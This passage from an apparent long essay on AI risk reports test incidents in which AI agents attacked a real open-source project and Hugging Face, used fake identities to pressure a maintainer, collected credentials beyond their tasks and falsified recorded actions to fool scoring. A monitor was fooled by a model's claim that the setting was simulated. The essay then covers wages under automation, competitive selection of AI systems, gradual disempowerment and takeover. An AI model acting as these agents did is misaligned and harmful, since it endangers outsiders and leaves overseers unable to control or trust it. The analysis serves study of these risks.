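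In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, which volunteers maintain in public. When a maintainer questioned the code, the agent used invented identities to press for the code's approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the third day after the activity began and ended all the runs within an hour.

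AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it against real people. It had never seen a model target individuals with this sort of deception. Yet the runs began four days after OpenAI announced that its own agents had attacked an outside company, so AISI could have foreseen an attack on outsiders, even if not the use of fake identities. AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

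In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution. This probably encouraged the agents to look elsewhere, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

In follow-up work published in October, Anthropic tested how much the model's knowledge mattered by replaying the run from a point before the attack. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays. Three other models in the same position did so in 0% to 13% of replays, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When researchers added a warning to Mythos 5's notes that real people could be harmed, its rate fell to 13%.

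The warning worked much less well once the attack was under way. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model stopped on its own in only 2% of those replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic's explanation is that the model's own progress notes made the plan look already approved. If so, a supervisor who waits for an agent to correct itself may be waiting when it is least likely to do so.

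### Were these just badly designed tests?

Some observers think the incidents reveal more about the tests than about the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a single outside company built all the tests behind Anthropic's breaches, and it faults that company rather than the four models. Fortune (2026) argued in July that OpenAI's agents were only trying to finish a task and did not know they were hacking Hugging Face. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

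On this view, the agents did what hacking tests require, and nobody had properly defined the limits. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). The comparison fits because a genie grants exactly what the wisher asked for.

Much of this is right. Better isolation would have prevented the Anthropic breaches, and the models had been told to attack *something*. OpenAI found that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym when it ran them with the public version of ChatGPT's instructions and software. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

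But the August reports on the Hugging Face attack weaken the claim that the agents didn't know what they were doing. They quote agents that described the attack as outside their task and probably unauthorised, and then took part. One agent paused over this concern until another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO" on the message board. A few agents refused to join because they considered the attack unethical, so refusing was possible in the same badly designed test.

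The test alone also doesn't easily explain the difference between models. If the set-up were the only cause, the three other models should have attacked the open-source project about as often as Mythos 5 did. The models had the opportunity to attack because the test was faulty, but their training made some of them far more likely to do so.

Simple obedience doesn't explain all of the evidence either. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have risked failing its task to help strangers. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group later, which is the kind of behaviour one would expect from convergent instrumental goals. They still had no grand purpose of their own, and everything they did grew out of trying to pass a test.

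Even if the genie comparison is right, a system can do harm without malice or rebellion when people leave something out of its instructions, as in the example of the complaints form. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI employ some of the world's most experienced AI testers, and all three made this mistake within the same few months.

### From these agents to superintelligence

None of these agents was close to superintelligence, so the incidents are not examples of a superior mind outwitting people. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, and they often got in one another's way. Mythos 5 failed to get its code past a volunteer.

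They also don't establish that the problem gets worse as models improve. In a simulated version of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so nobody knows what they would have done on the real internet.

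It is even harder to tell from these cases whether people could detect misbehaviour by a much more capable system. Investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face mainly because the agents had written down their plans. About 7% of the agents whose records they examined had falsified some of the recorded actions, but the agents were trying to fool the scoring program and made little effort to hide their reasoning. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of that reasoning during these tests, but says the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

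Anthropic had a less encouraging result when it tried a similar monitor on the Mythos 5 breach. The monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated and raised no alarm.

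## Could AI systems out-compete people in the economy?

An AI system could leave people worse off without breaking any rules, by doing their work for less money. The standard reassurance is *comparative advantage*, a principle developed by the economist David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century, which says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

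Suppose an AI system that controls a robot can do two jobs much faster than a person. The figures in this example and the next are invented.

| | Pages translated per hour | Bicycles repaired per hour | Pages given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The AI system is 50 times better at translating but only ten times better at repairs. In an eight-hour day, a person working alone could repair four bicycles and translate eight pages. If the AI system's owner offers five translated pages for each repair, the person can spend the whole day on bicycles, keep four of the repairs and trade the other four for 20 pages, 12 more than before. The owner gains too, because the AI system can translate 40 pages in the time it would need for those four repairs, and the owner gives up only 20.

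The size of the AI system's lead makes no difference. If it became a thousand times faster at both jobs, it would still give up ten pages to do a repair, while the person would give up two, so both would gain from trading a repair for any number of pages in between.

### A gain from trade is not a living wage

In the example, the AI system's owner wants the person's help because the system's time is scarce. But as computing became cheaper, a company could run more copies until it had enough to do both jobs. As the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo explains in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), when one producer is that large, it makes both goods, and its own costs set their relative price. A repair would then be worth ten pages, which is a better price for the person than five, but pages and repairs might both be worth very little by then.

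If an employer can replace an hour of someone's work with $20 worth of computing, the employer has no reason to pay that person much more than $20 an hour. If the cost of that computing falls to 20 cents, the wage can't stay much above 20 cents either. A person whose food and rent cost $30 a day used to earn that in an hour and a half, but would now earn only about $1.60 in an eight-hour day.

Comparative advantage still holds in this example, since earning $1.60 is better than earning nothing. But it guarantees only that people gain from trading, and the gain may be too small to live on. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) points out that anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work.

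How bad a wage of 20 cents would be depends on other prices. If AI made everything else a hundred times cheaper, 20 cents would buy what $20 used to buy. But growing food takes land, and cheaper computing doesn't create more land. Land could become more expensive if AI companies wanted it for data centres and power stations.

### What happens to wages in economic models

Economists have modelled this future in several ways. Their results differ mainly because they assume different things about how cheap computing gets, whether some tasks always need a person, and whether land or other resources run short.

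*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an early paper on this question by Robin Hanson, models an economy in which computers start with the jobs where people have the smallest advantage over them. At this stage computers raise wages, because each job makes the others more valuable. An architect can design more buildings, for instance, if a computer does the structural calculations. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs, and once they do most of them, wages fall roughly as fast as computer prices. Hanson assumes these prices halve every two years, so wages would fall by about 29% a year. The economy would meanwhile double every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

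Hanson's result depends on computers continuing to get cheaper relative to everything else. He also gives an exception, in which rich people want some services only from other people, perhaps for the status of having a human waiter. If this kept labour's share of the economy at 5% instead of letting it fall to zero, wages would rise along with output, and the economy would still double every 27 months.

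In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) focus on whether there is a limit to how difficult human work can be. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. The human brain has finite computing power, so there may be a hardest task that people can do, and machines will eventually be able to do it too. If there is no hardest task, people may always have some work that machines can't do. They simulate four scenarios.

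| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | They rise roughly in step with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
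| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages could collapse even while some tasks still need people, because people who lose their old tasks crowd into the remaining ones. Once there are more than enough workers for those, some have to compete with machines again. Workers in the model are interchangeable, so everyone's wage falls to what a machine would earn. Wages recover in the last scenario because firms keep building machines until human labour is scarce again.

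Korinek and Suh agree with the common reply that technology has always created new jobs, but they argue that new jobs combine old abilities. Writing instructions for a chatbot was a new job, for example, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that could already do each of these things could do the new job as soon as it appeared, so past job creation is reassuring only as long as people have some ability that machines lack.

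Restrepo assumes that AI can do all work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Workers' share of total income then falls towards zero. Unlike in Hanson's model, wages don't fall forever, because computing can eventually produce everything the economy needs to grow. Goods therefore become abundant along with computing, and the amount a wage can buy settles at a fixed level.

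Restrepo finds that total wages end up higher than before AI. He argues that some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If the AI economy paid workers less in total than they earned before, moving people into such zones would increase output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. This result applies to workers as a group, so a translator who used to earn a high salary for a rare skill could still lose a lot.

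The zone would also need land, and its farmers would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production depends on resources like land. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, the total income from wages and land would still rise, but that would be little help to people who own no land.

Barnett thinks fixed resources will decide the outcome in the long run. He uses a standard equation for output:

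Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour from people and AI systems together, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour:

wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b · W^c

Suppose, for example, that a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. If AI makes labour and capital ten times as plentiful but the amount of land stays the same, the wage is multiplied by 10^(−0.4) × 10^0.3, or about 0.79, so it falls by about a fifth. If labour and capital grow a millionfold, it falls by about three-quarters. Better technology could offset these losses. In the tenfold case, A would only have to rise by about 26%.

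Barnett expects technology to keep up for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but argues that it can't do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. After progress slows, he expects wages to fall as they did in farming societies, where population growth used up the gains. In those societies, starvation eventually reduced the number of workers, which stopped wages from staying below subsistence. AI would remove this floor if machines could work for less than it costs to feed a person.

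He guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The physical limits of technology are presumably much further away than 20 years, so the 20-year guess depends mostly on another part of his argument, that companies might be able to add AI workers much faster than factories and railways. That could certainly happen, but AI workers could also help build the factories.

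Korinek and Suh's own extensions of their model show that its results depend heavily on these assumptions. If a fixed resource such as minerals receives a tenth of all income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years instead of rising forever. If AI also speeds up technological progress, wages can rise rapidly again after collapsing. They didn't model both effects together, so their results don't show which would be stronger.

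The models also differ on work that people might prefer humans to do. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of them, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. Restrepo agrees that people may keep working in hospitality or live entertainment, but he thinks their wages would still have a ceiling, because customers would switch to AI if human service became too expensive. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch, and most wouldn't. His argument is weaker for a football match or a wedding, where people are paying partly for the human involvement, but it is hard to imagine most of the population earning a living that way.

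*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, concludes that full automation of production would dramatically raise growth and reduce labour's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall. A decline in labour's share is therefore a much safer prediction than starvation wages. It may also matter more for who controls the future, because people could become richer while losing economic influence.

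### Has it started?

Even forecasts of rapid change over the next few years are much milder than these long-run results. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI leaves wages in cognitive occupations 11.5% lower in 2030 than they would have been without it, and makes other wages grow faster.

So far, there has been no general loss of jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at the firms in their sample rose by about 6%. In the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4%.

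Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them.

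That pattern is consistent with AI replacing junior staff, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the effect is smaller in national surveys. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring started falling about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed occupations. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after accounting for remote work, and it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

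Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many were looking for work, compared with earlier summers. Their unemployment also didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but didn't count as officially unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

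These findings conflict less than they appear to. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a warehouse instead lowers employment in exposed occupations, but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu could also have missed a modest effect, because they used a national survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider too imprecise for small groups of workers. AI may be making it harder for young people to start certain careers, but neither study shows that it is displacing workers in general.

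A healthy job market is weak evidence about the long run, though, because in several of the models wages rise early in automation and fall only later. It is better evidence against the fastest scenarios. If AI were going to do every human task within a few years, as in Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, we would expect experienced workers to feel the effects soon.

### The fate of the horse

Hanson compares workers to horses. Early technology made horses more useful, since a horse with a carriage could do more than a horse alone, but cars later replaced them. The United States had roughly 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million by 1960.

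Comparative advantage also applied to horses, but it didn't protect them. Tractors and lorries were better at almost everything, but there must have been some hauling that a horse could have done at a low enough price. That price no longer covered the hay and the stable, so owners stopped breeding horses and sold many for slaughter.

People are more versatile than horses, which is a good explanation of why earlier machines didn't replace them in the same way. When machines took over farm work, many farm workers retrained as mechanics, which horses couldn't do. But versatility won't protect people from AI that can learn the new jobs too.

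A better reply is that horses owned nothing and had no vote. They couldn't buy shares in tractor companies or elect a government that taxed tractors to support them. Nobody ran the economy for their benefit, so when their work lost its value, they had no other claim on what the economy produced. People have other claims through their property and political rights, so for them the comparison is a warning about relying on wages alone. Whether they would share the horses' fate depends on how secure those claims remain.

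### Could people live on capital instead?

In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that full automation would make wages collapse but would probably leave most people much better off, because they would have income from investments and other sources. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it also follows from most of the models above. Hanson also finds that people's incomes could rise rapidly while wages fell, as long as people kept a constant fraction of all capital.

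The economy would probably produce plenty to share. Suppose it produces 100 units of goods a year, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. AI then increases production to 1,000 units, but total wages fall to 30. A tax of about 3% on the owners' 970 units would replace the 30 units the workers had lost. Moravec's proposal to tax the robots' output would therefore cost the owners little in such an economy. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns.

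Transfers would cost much less than protecting wages by holding AI back. Korinek and Suh consider a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their simulation, the government steps in after 14 years, and wages then rise steadily instead of collapsing. Little output is lost at first, but eventually almost all of what the economy could have produced is lost.

Without transfers, many people would struggle to replace lost wages with income from capital. Someone who earns $40,000 a year would need $1 million of capital to get the same income from a 4% return. If AI raised returns to 20%, $200,000 would be enough, but many households have much less than that, and they would have to save it before their wages fell. Countries could face the same problem. A government can tax the data centres and companies within its borders, but if its citizens own few of the world's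 AI companies and the country hosts little of the computing, it may have little to tax. Workers there could lose their wages to AI systems whose profits went abroad.

Even people who start with plenty of capital could end up owning a tiny share of the total. Suppose all capital earns 20% a year. Most people spend a quarter of their return, so their capital grows by 15% a year, while a few owners reinvest everything. After 20 years, most people have about 16 times as much capital as before, but the ratio of their capital to that of the owners who reinvest everything has fallen to 43% of what it was. After a century, it has fallen to below 2%. The same would happen if the law allowed AI systems to own property and they reinvested all their profits.

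Such people would be very rich by today's standards and could buy as many ordinary goods as they liked. They would find it harder to buy things in fixed supply, such as land, because the price depends on what others can offer. Political influence may work the same way, if it depends on outspending other people. So capital could protect people's living standards for a long time without preserving their control over the economy's direction.

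All of these claims also depend on somebody enforcing them. A share certificate has value because courts and police back it, and because powerful AI systems and their owners trade for what they want instead of taking it. A universal income lasts only as long as the government chooses to pay it. Restrepo points out that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the economy he describes "we would not be missed". A strike would then threaten nobody, and governments that no longer needed people's work would have less reason to keep their promises.

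## Would competition select for AI systems that displace people?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among governments and companies works like natural selection and will favour AI systems that gain resources and influence at people's expense. A government could keep its promises to citizens whose work it no longer needed, and a company could keep employees it could replace, but both would have to compete with rivals that did not.

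### Natural selection without biology

Natural selection doesn't require genes, or even living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it in 1970, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all of them:

1. Individuals vary. Companies give AI agents different goals, tools and limits to suit different jobs.
2. New individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing models, or train new ones with data and methods that worked before.
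3. Some variants spread faster than others. Companies copy the systems that do well and drop the rest.

If one company tells its agents never to break the law and a rival tells its agents not to get caught, the rival's agents can do everything the law-abiding ones can and more, so they will probably earn more. Other companies then copy the rival or lose business. Similarly, a company that wants to cut costs will find it easier to switch off a system that works alone than one that its daily operations depend on. The system it depends on is therefore more likely to survive, whether or not it has any wish to.

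A small advantage is enough for one type of agent to become the majority if there are many generations. Suppose 1% of agents have the looser rule and spread 10% faster per generation than the others. They make up half of all agents after about 48 generations and 99% after about 96. Reaching half takes almost half a century if a generation lasts a year, but less than a year if it lasts a week.

Hendrycks calls such traits "selfish" if they help a system spread, often at the expense of others, regardless of what the system intends. Taking over someone's job often counts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, also counts helping people to develop more intelligent AI that is harder to interpret. Under a definition this broad, selfish AI will almost certainly spread, but this is less alarming than it sounds because a dishwasher would also meet the definition.

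Web browsers are one of Hendrycks's own examples. They vary, inherit features and compete, and Google's Chrome displaced Internet Explorer largely because it worked better for users. Meeting Lewontin's conditions for natural selection therefore doesn't determine whether the winners will be bad for people.

He replies that evolution produces kindness only in special circumstances, and that these would not make AI systems kind to people. Animals help their relatives, those who can return the favour, and fellow members of groups that do better by cooperating. Highly capable AI systems would resemble each other more than they resemble people, would gain little from human favours, and might form more effective groups without people.

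### When one competitor excludes another

Ecologists have a precise model of how one population can eliminate another. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed it independently, and it has one equation for each competitor:

dN₁/dt = g₁ · N₁ · (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂ · N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = g₂ · N₂ · (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁ · N₁)/K₂)

N₁ is the number of natives and N₂ the number of newcomers. The g terms are their growth rates when both populations are small, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of each that the environment could support without the other. The term α₁₂ is how much a newcomer takes from the natives' supply relative to how much a native takes. If it is 0.5, two newcomers use as much of that supply as one native.

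The newcomers drive out the natives if

α₁₂ · K₂ > K₁ and α₂₁ · K₁ < K₂.

The left inequality means that a full population of newcomers leaves too little for a few natives to recover. The right inequality means that a few newcomers can multiply even when the native population is full. If the right inequality holds but α₁₂ · K₂ is below K₁, the two populations coexist. The examples below assume that K₁ = 100 and α₂₁ = 0.5.

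| Newcomers the environment can support (K₂) | Effect of each newcomer on the natives (α₁₂) | Natives in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 51 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −0.05 | 146 |

A *niche* is the set of resources and conditions that a species depends on. The principle of competitive exclusion holds that two species can't share exactly the same niche forever if its resources are limited. People need food, clean water, air and somewhere to live, while AI systems need chips, electricity and cooling. They overlap mainly in their use of land, energy, water and minerals, along with investment, customers' spending and political influence. The overlap is partial, but in the third row of the table even a small overlap eliminates the natives because there are so many newcomers.

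In the last row, the natives benefit because each newcomer adds to their supply. AI systems could do the same for people by designing better crops or cheaper houses. The equations also treat the α terms as fixed, whereas a government could change them by keeping data centres off farmland. And people own today's AI systems, whereas no native species owns its competitors. The model is useful for showing that the outcome depends on how much AI takes from people, how much it gives back and how large it grows, but it can't be used to predict those quantities.

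### The mammals that met at Panama

Moravec's comparison with South American mammals seems to offer a real case of one group displacing another. In his account, northern mammals moved south after the isthmus of Panama rose, and within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials. He says the northern mammals won because their bodies and brains worked slightly better.

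Palaeontologists now give a more complicated account. The exchange of animals between North and South America lasted millions of years, and many of the large southern plant-eaters were not marsupials. Armadillos, porcupines and opossums moved north and still live there. Opossums, which are marsupials, also remain common in South America.

Prevosti and colleagues (2013) found that the South American predators related to marsupials had declined before the large northern carnivores arrived, so competition with those carnivores can't have caused the decline. These predators had seemed the clearest victims of competition because cats and dogs took over their role as predators.

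Northern mammals did come out ahead overall. Carrillo and colleagues (2020) analysed about 20,000 fossil records and found that the imbalance came from higher extinction among native southern mammals, not from northern mammals crossing at a higher rate or producing new species unusually fast. Competition could explain the extinctions, but so could new predators or a changing climate, and researchers still disagree about how much each contributed.

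Giant ground sloths and the rhinoceros-sized *Toxodon* lived alongside northern mammals until near the end of the last ice age, when they disappeared not long after people arrived. Researchers dispute how far hunting was to blame. If it was the main cause, AI would be better compared to humans, who threatened these animals by hunting them cleverly rather than by competing with them for food. Either way, the fossils don't support the idea that a slightly superior competitor quickly eliminates all its rivals.

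### Bred like dogs, or wild like wolves?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that this would make AI selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, but breeders decide which dogs reproduce and remove those that attack people, so many breeds are meek and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and AI developers still control it by choosing which models to build, release and withdraw. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that selection for usefulness produces systems that are submissive or *sycophantic*, meaning they slavishly please their users.

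This is a strong objection to the claim that competition must produce power-hungry AI, but it is less reassuring about safety in general. Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that an army could breed AI for lethality, as people have bred some dogs for fighting. Selection can also produce faults that nobody intended, such as sycophancy, because users reward answers they like. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits likely to spread.

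A system that understood how developers selected models might hide the traits they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument is circular, because the system would already have to be selfish to want to hide anything. They say evolution could be the cause only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers noticing and stopping it, and that they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

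Charles Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to behave differently during his test, even though they had no motive to hide. He had less control over them than developers have over language models, because the programs reproduced on their own, but developers also have to select on what they can observe.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry agree with their critic Boudry that AI would become far more dangerous if it went *feral*, copying itself without supervision and competing for computing time and money. *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. The Hungarian research network HUN-REN reports that the three want human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". They note that AI systems that reproduce could pass on what they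 had learned and improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. Boudry replies in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that AI is further from going feral than they suggest.

AI systems are taking over some of the work of developing AI. Boudry and Friederich observed that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself. By August 2026, however, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, under human supervision. They argue that a self-improving system would choose its successors deliberately, so selection still wouldn't be blind. That is probably right, but the system would choose successors that suit its own purposes, which are safe for people only if the system is aligned.

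### Institutions that stop needing people

Even if AI were perfectly obedient, its owners would still compete with each other. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future through this competition even if no AI system seeks power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

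An imaginary furniture company uses AI to forecast demand, while its managers approve every purchase. A rival lets AI set prices and choose suppliers without approval, so it reacts within seconds when timber gets cheaper. The managers can't keep up, so the board gives the company's own AI the same freedom. The company then stops training junior buyers because it doesn't expect to need them, and ten years later nobody there knows how to take these decisions back from the AI.

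The employees used to have influence because the company couldn't make furniture without them, but now production would continue even if they went on strike. Customers keep some influence as long as they have money, but if wages shrink, more of the orders come from other automated companies. At each stage the managers made a sensible choice and the AI did what they asked.

A state could go through similar stages. Suppose it collects 100 units of revenue a year, 70 from taxes on people's wages and spending and 30 from companies. It therefore has good reason to keep its people educated, healthy and reasonably content. After automation it collects 300 units, 285 of them from AI companies. If every citizen stopped paying, it would lose only 5% of its income.

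The government also comes to rely less on people to enforce its decisions. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a government dares to order. Autonomous weapons might remove that limit, and AI surveillance could help the government stop a protest before it began. If officials used AI to draft and interpret laws, citizens might need AI to understand their rights. Elections could continue throughout, with politicians relying on AI to advise them and carry out their decisions.

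Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of *rentier states*, which rely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens, and tend to have weaker political participation. The evidence is suggestive, but Norway has plenty of oil and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Retired people are another counterexample, since they do little paid work but governments still seek their support because they vote.

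One reply is that votes matter only because officials, judges and soldiers act on the result. While people hold those jobs, a government that ignored an election would need many of them to cooperate. If AI did the jobs instead, the outcome would depend on whom the AI obeyed. Norway's example therefore offers some reassurance about governments that depend less on their citizens for money, but little about governments that no longer depend on them for force.

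Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human followers. A minor example is "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. News stories and posts about it entered the training data of later models, and with a few lines of text, users can now get other companies' models to imitate it.

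People might hope to use one institution to repair another, for instance by having the state tax AI companies to support everyone who has lost their wages. That would solve the immediate problem, but it would make people depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like this one for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable because chip factories and data centres need political stability and confident investors. Mass unemployment could bring unrest or a hostile government long before people had lost the power to intervene. The assumption is more plausible in the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where people would have much less reason to revolt because they grow richer in absolute terms, even as their share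 of economic power shrinks.

### Firms that trade only with each other

In a 2023 paper that Kulveit and colleagues quote, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe how an economy might stop serving people altogether. Competition pushes companies to automate their work so they can operate faster, and to prefer dealing with other automated companies because those deals are faster too.

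Suppose making a product requires ten deals in sequence, and an automated company answers an offer in one second while a company run by people takes a day. The deals take ten seconds if all ten suppliers are automated, but more than a day if even one is run by people. Companies run by people could therefore lose business even if their prices are competitive.

Critch and Russell use the term "production web" for a group of automated companies that supply one another. An automated mine might sell metal to a robot factory, which sells robots back to the mine and to the power company that supplies them both. Once the companies can meet all of one another's needs, they have no commercial reason to look after people, who are no longer their workers or customers. They might then use up resources that people need to survive, or cause pollution that kills them.

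In 2024 Critch estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control after AGI arrives, in a way that leads to extinction. He placed four-fifths of that probability in the 2030s. These figures are personal judgements, and the production web alone doesn't explain several of the steps on the path to extinction.

The argument that competition would displace people is missing a step about who owns the companies. Companies pay profits to shareholders, and as long as these are people, part of the economy will make what people want to buy. Companies could trade entirely among themselves only if they reinvested nearly all their profits. Competition favors this, because companies that reinvest everything grow faster than those that pay dividends. But shareholders can demand dividends and governments can tax profits, unless people have already lost the power to enforce such claims.

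### Changing what competition rewards

Regulation can reverse selection without catching every offender. In the earlier example, agents willing to break the law spread 10% faster than the rest. If inspectors find and withdraw 15% of them in each generation, their relative growth becomes 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935, so they gradually disappear. At 5%, it is 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, and they keep spreading. Inspectors must therefore remove more than about 9% per generation to reverse the selection, and this threshold rises if breaking the law becomes more profitable. Agents that are good at looking innocent are also harder to catch.

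Aviation is an encouraging precedent. Airlines and aircraft makers compete hard, but in the United States a regulator must approve new designs, and Hendrycks reports that commercial aviation deaths fell by 95% over 20 years. Boudry and Friederich also use aviation to argue that competition need not favour dangerous products.

However, a plane crash is obvious, and it harms the airline's own customers. When a company replaces its managers with AI, the company may profit while everyone else loses influence. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more a restriction costs, the more reason companies have to evade it. A country that held back alone might also end up weaker than countries whose people had given up more control.

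Competitive pressure is greatest in war. Hendrycks imagines leaders who face certain defeat unless they give their weapons more autonomy. They think there is a 10% chance of losing control of the weapons if they do. They might well take the risk, even though everyone would be safer if both sides refrained. National safety rules can remove dangerous products, but they are much less effective against rivalry between states. The states would have to agree on limits and be able to check that the others kept them.

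Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and of major business decisions, limiting what AI may own, and developing AI delegates that represent individual people. They see most limits on AI's influence as stopgaps and say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Does this require rapid self-improvement?

People could lose influence this way without an intelligence explosion. AI would only have to become a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of the roles that give them influence, however long that took. Slow progress might make each loss easier to overlook.

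Recursive self-improvement would speed the process up by fitting more generations into each year, so harmful traits could spread before regulators had learned to recognise them. Greater efficiency would also allow many more AI systems to run on the same resources, which is how a small overlap leads to exclusion in the third row of the table. When the conditions for exclusion hold, the growth rates g₁ and g₂ affect how soon the natives disappear but not which side wins.

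Extremely fast self-improvement could instead end the competition. Natural selection depends on a varied population, and Hendrycks assumes that many AI systems will improve gradually alongside one another. If one system pulled far ahead of the others, its goals would matter much more than the traits that competition had favoured.

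## Could a system that got far ahead take control?

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in capability large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Under Bostrom's definition, the holder's advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*). The holder could be a government, a company or an AI system that nobody controls.

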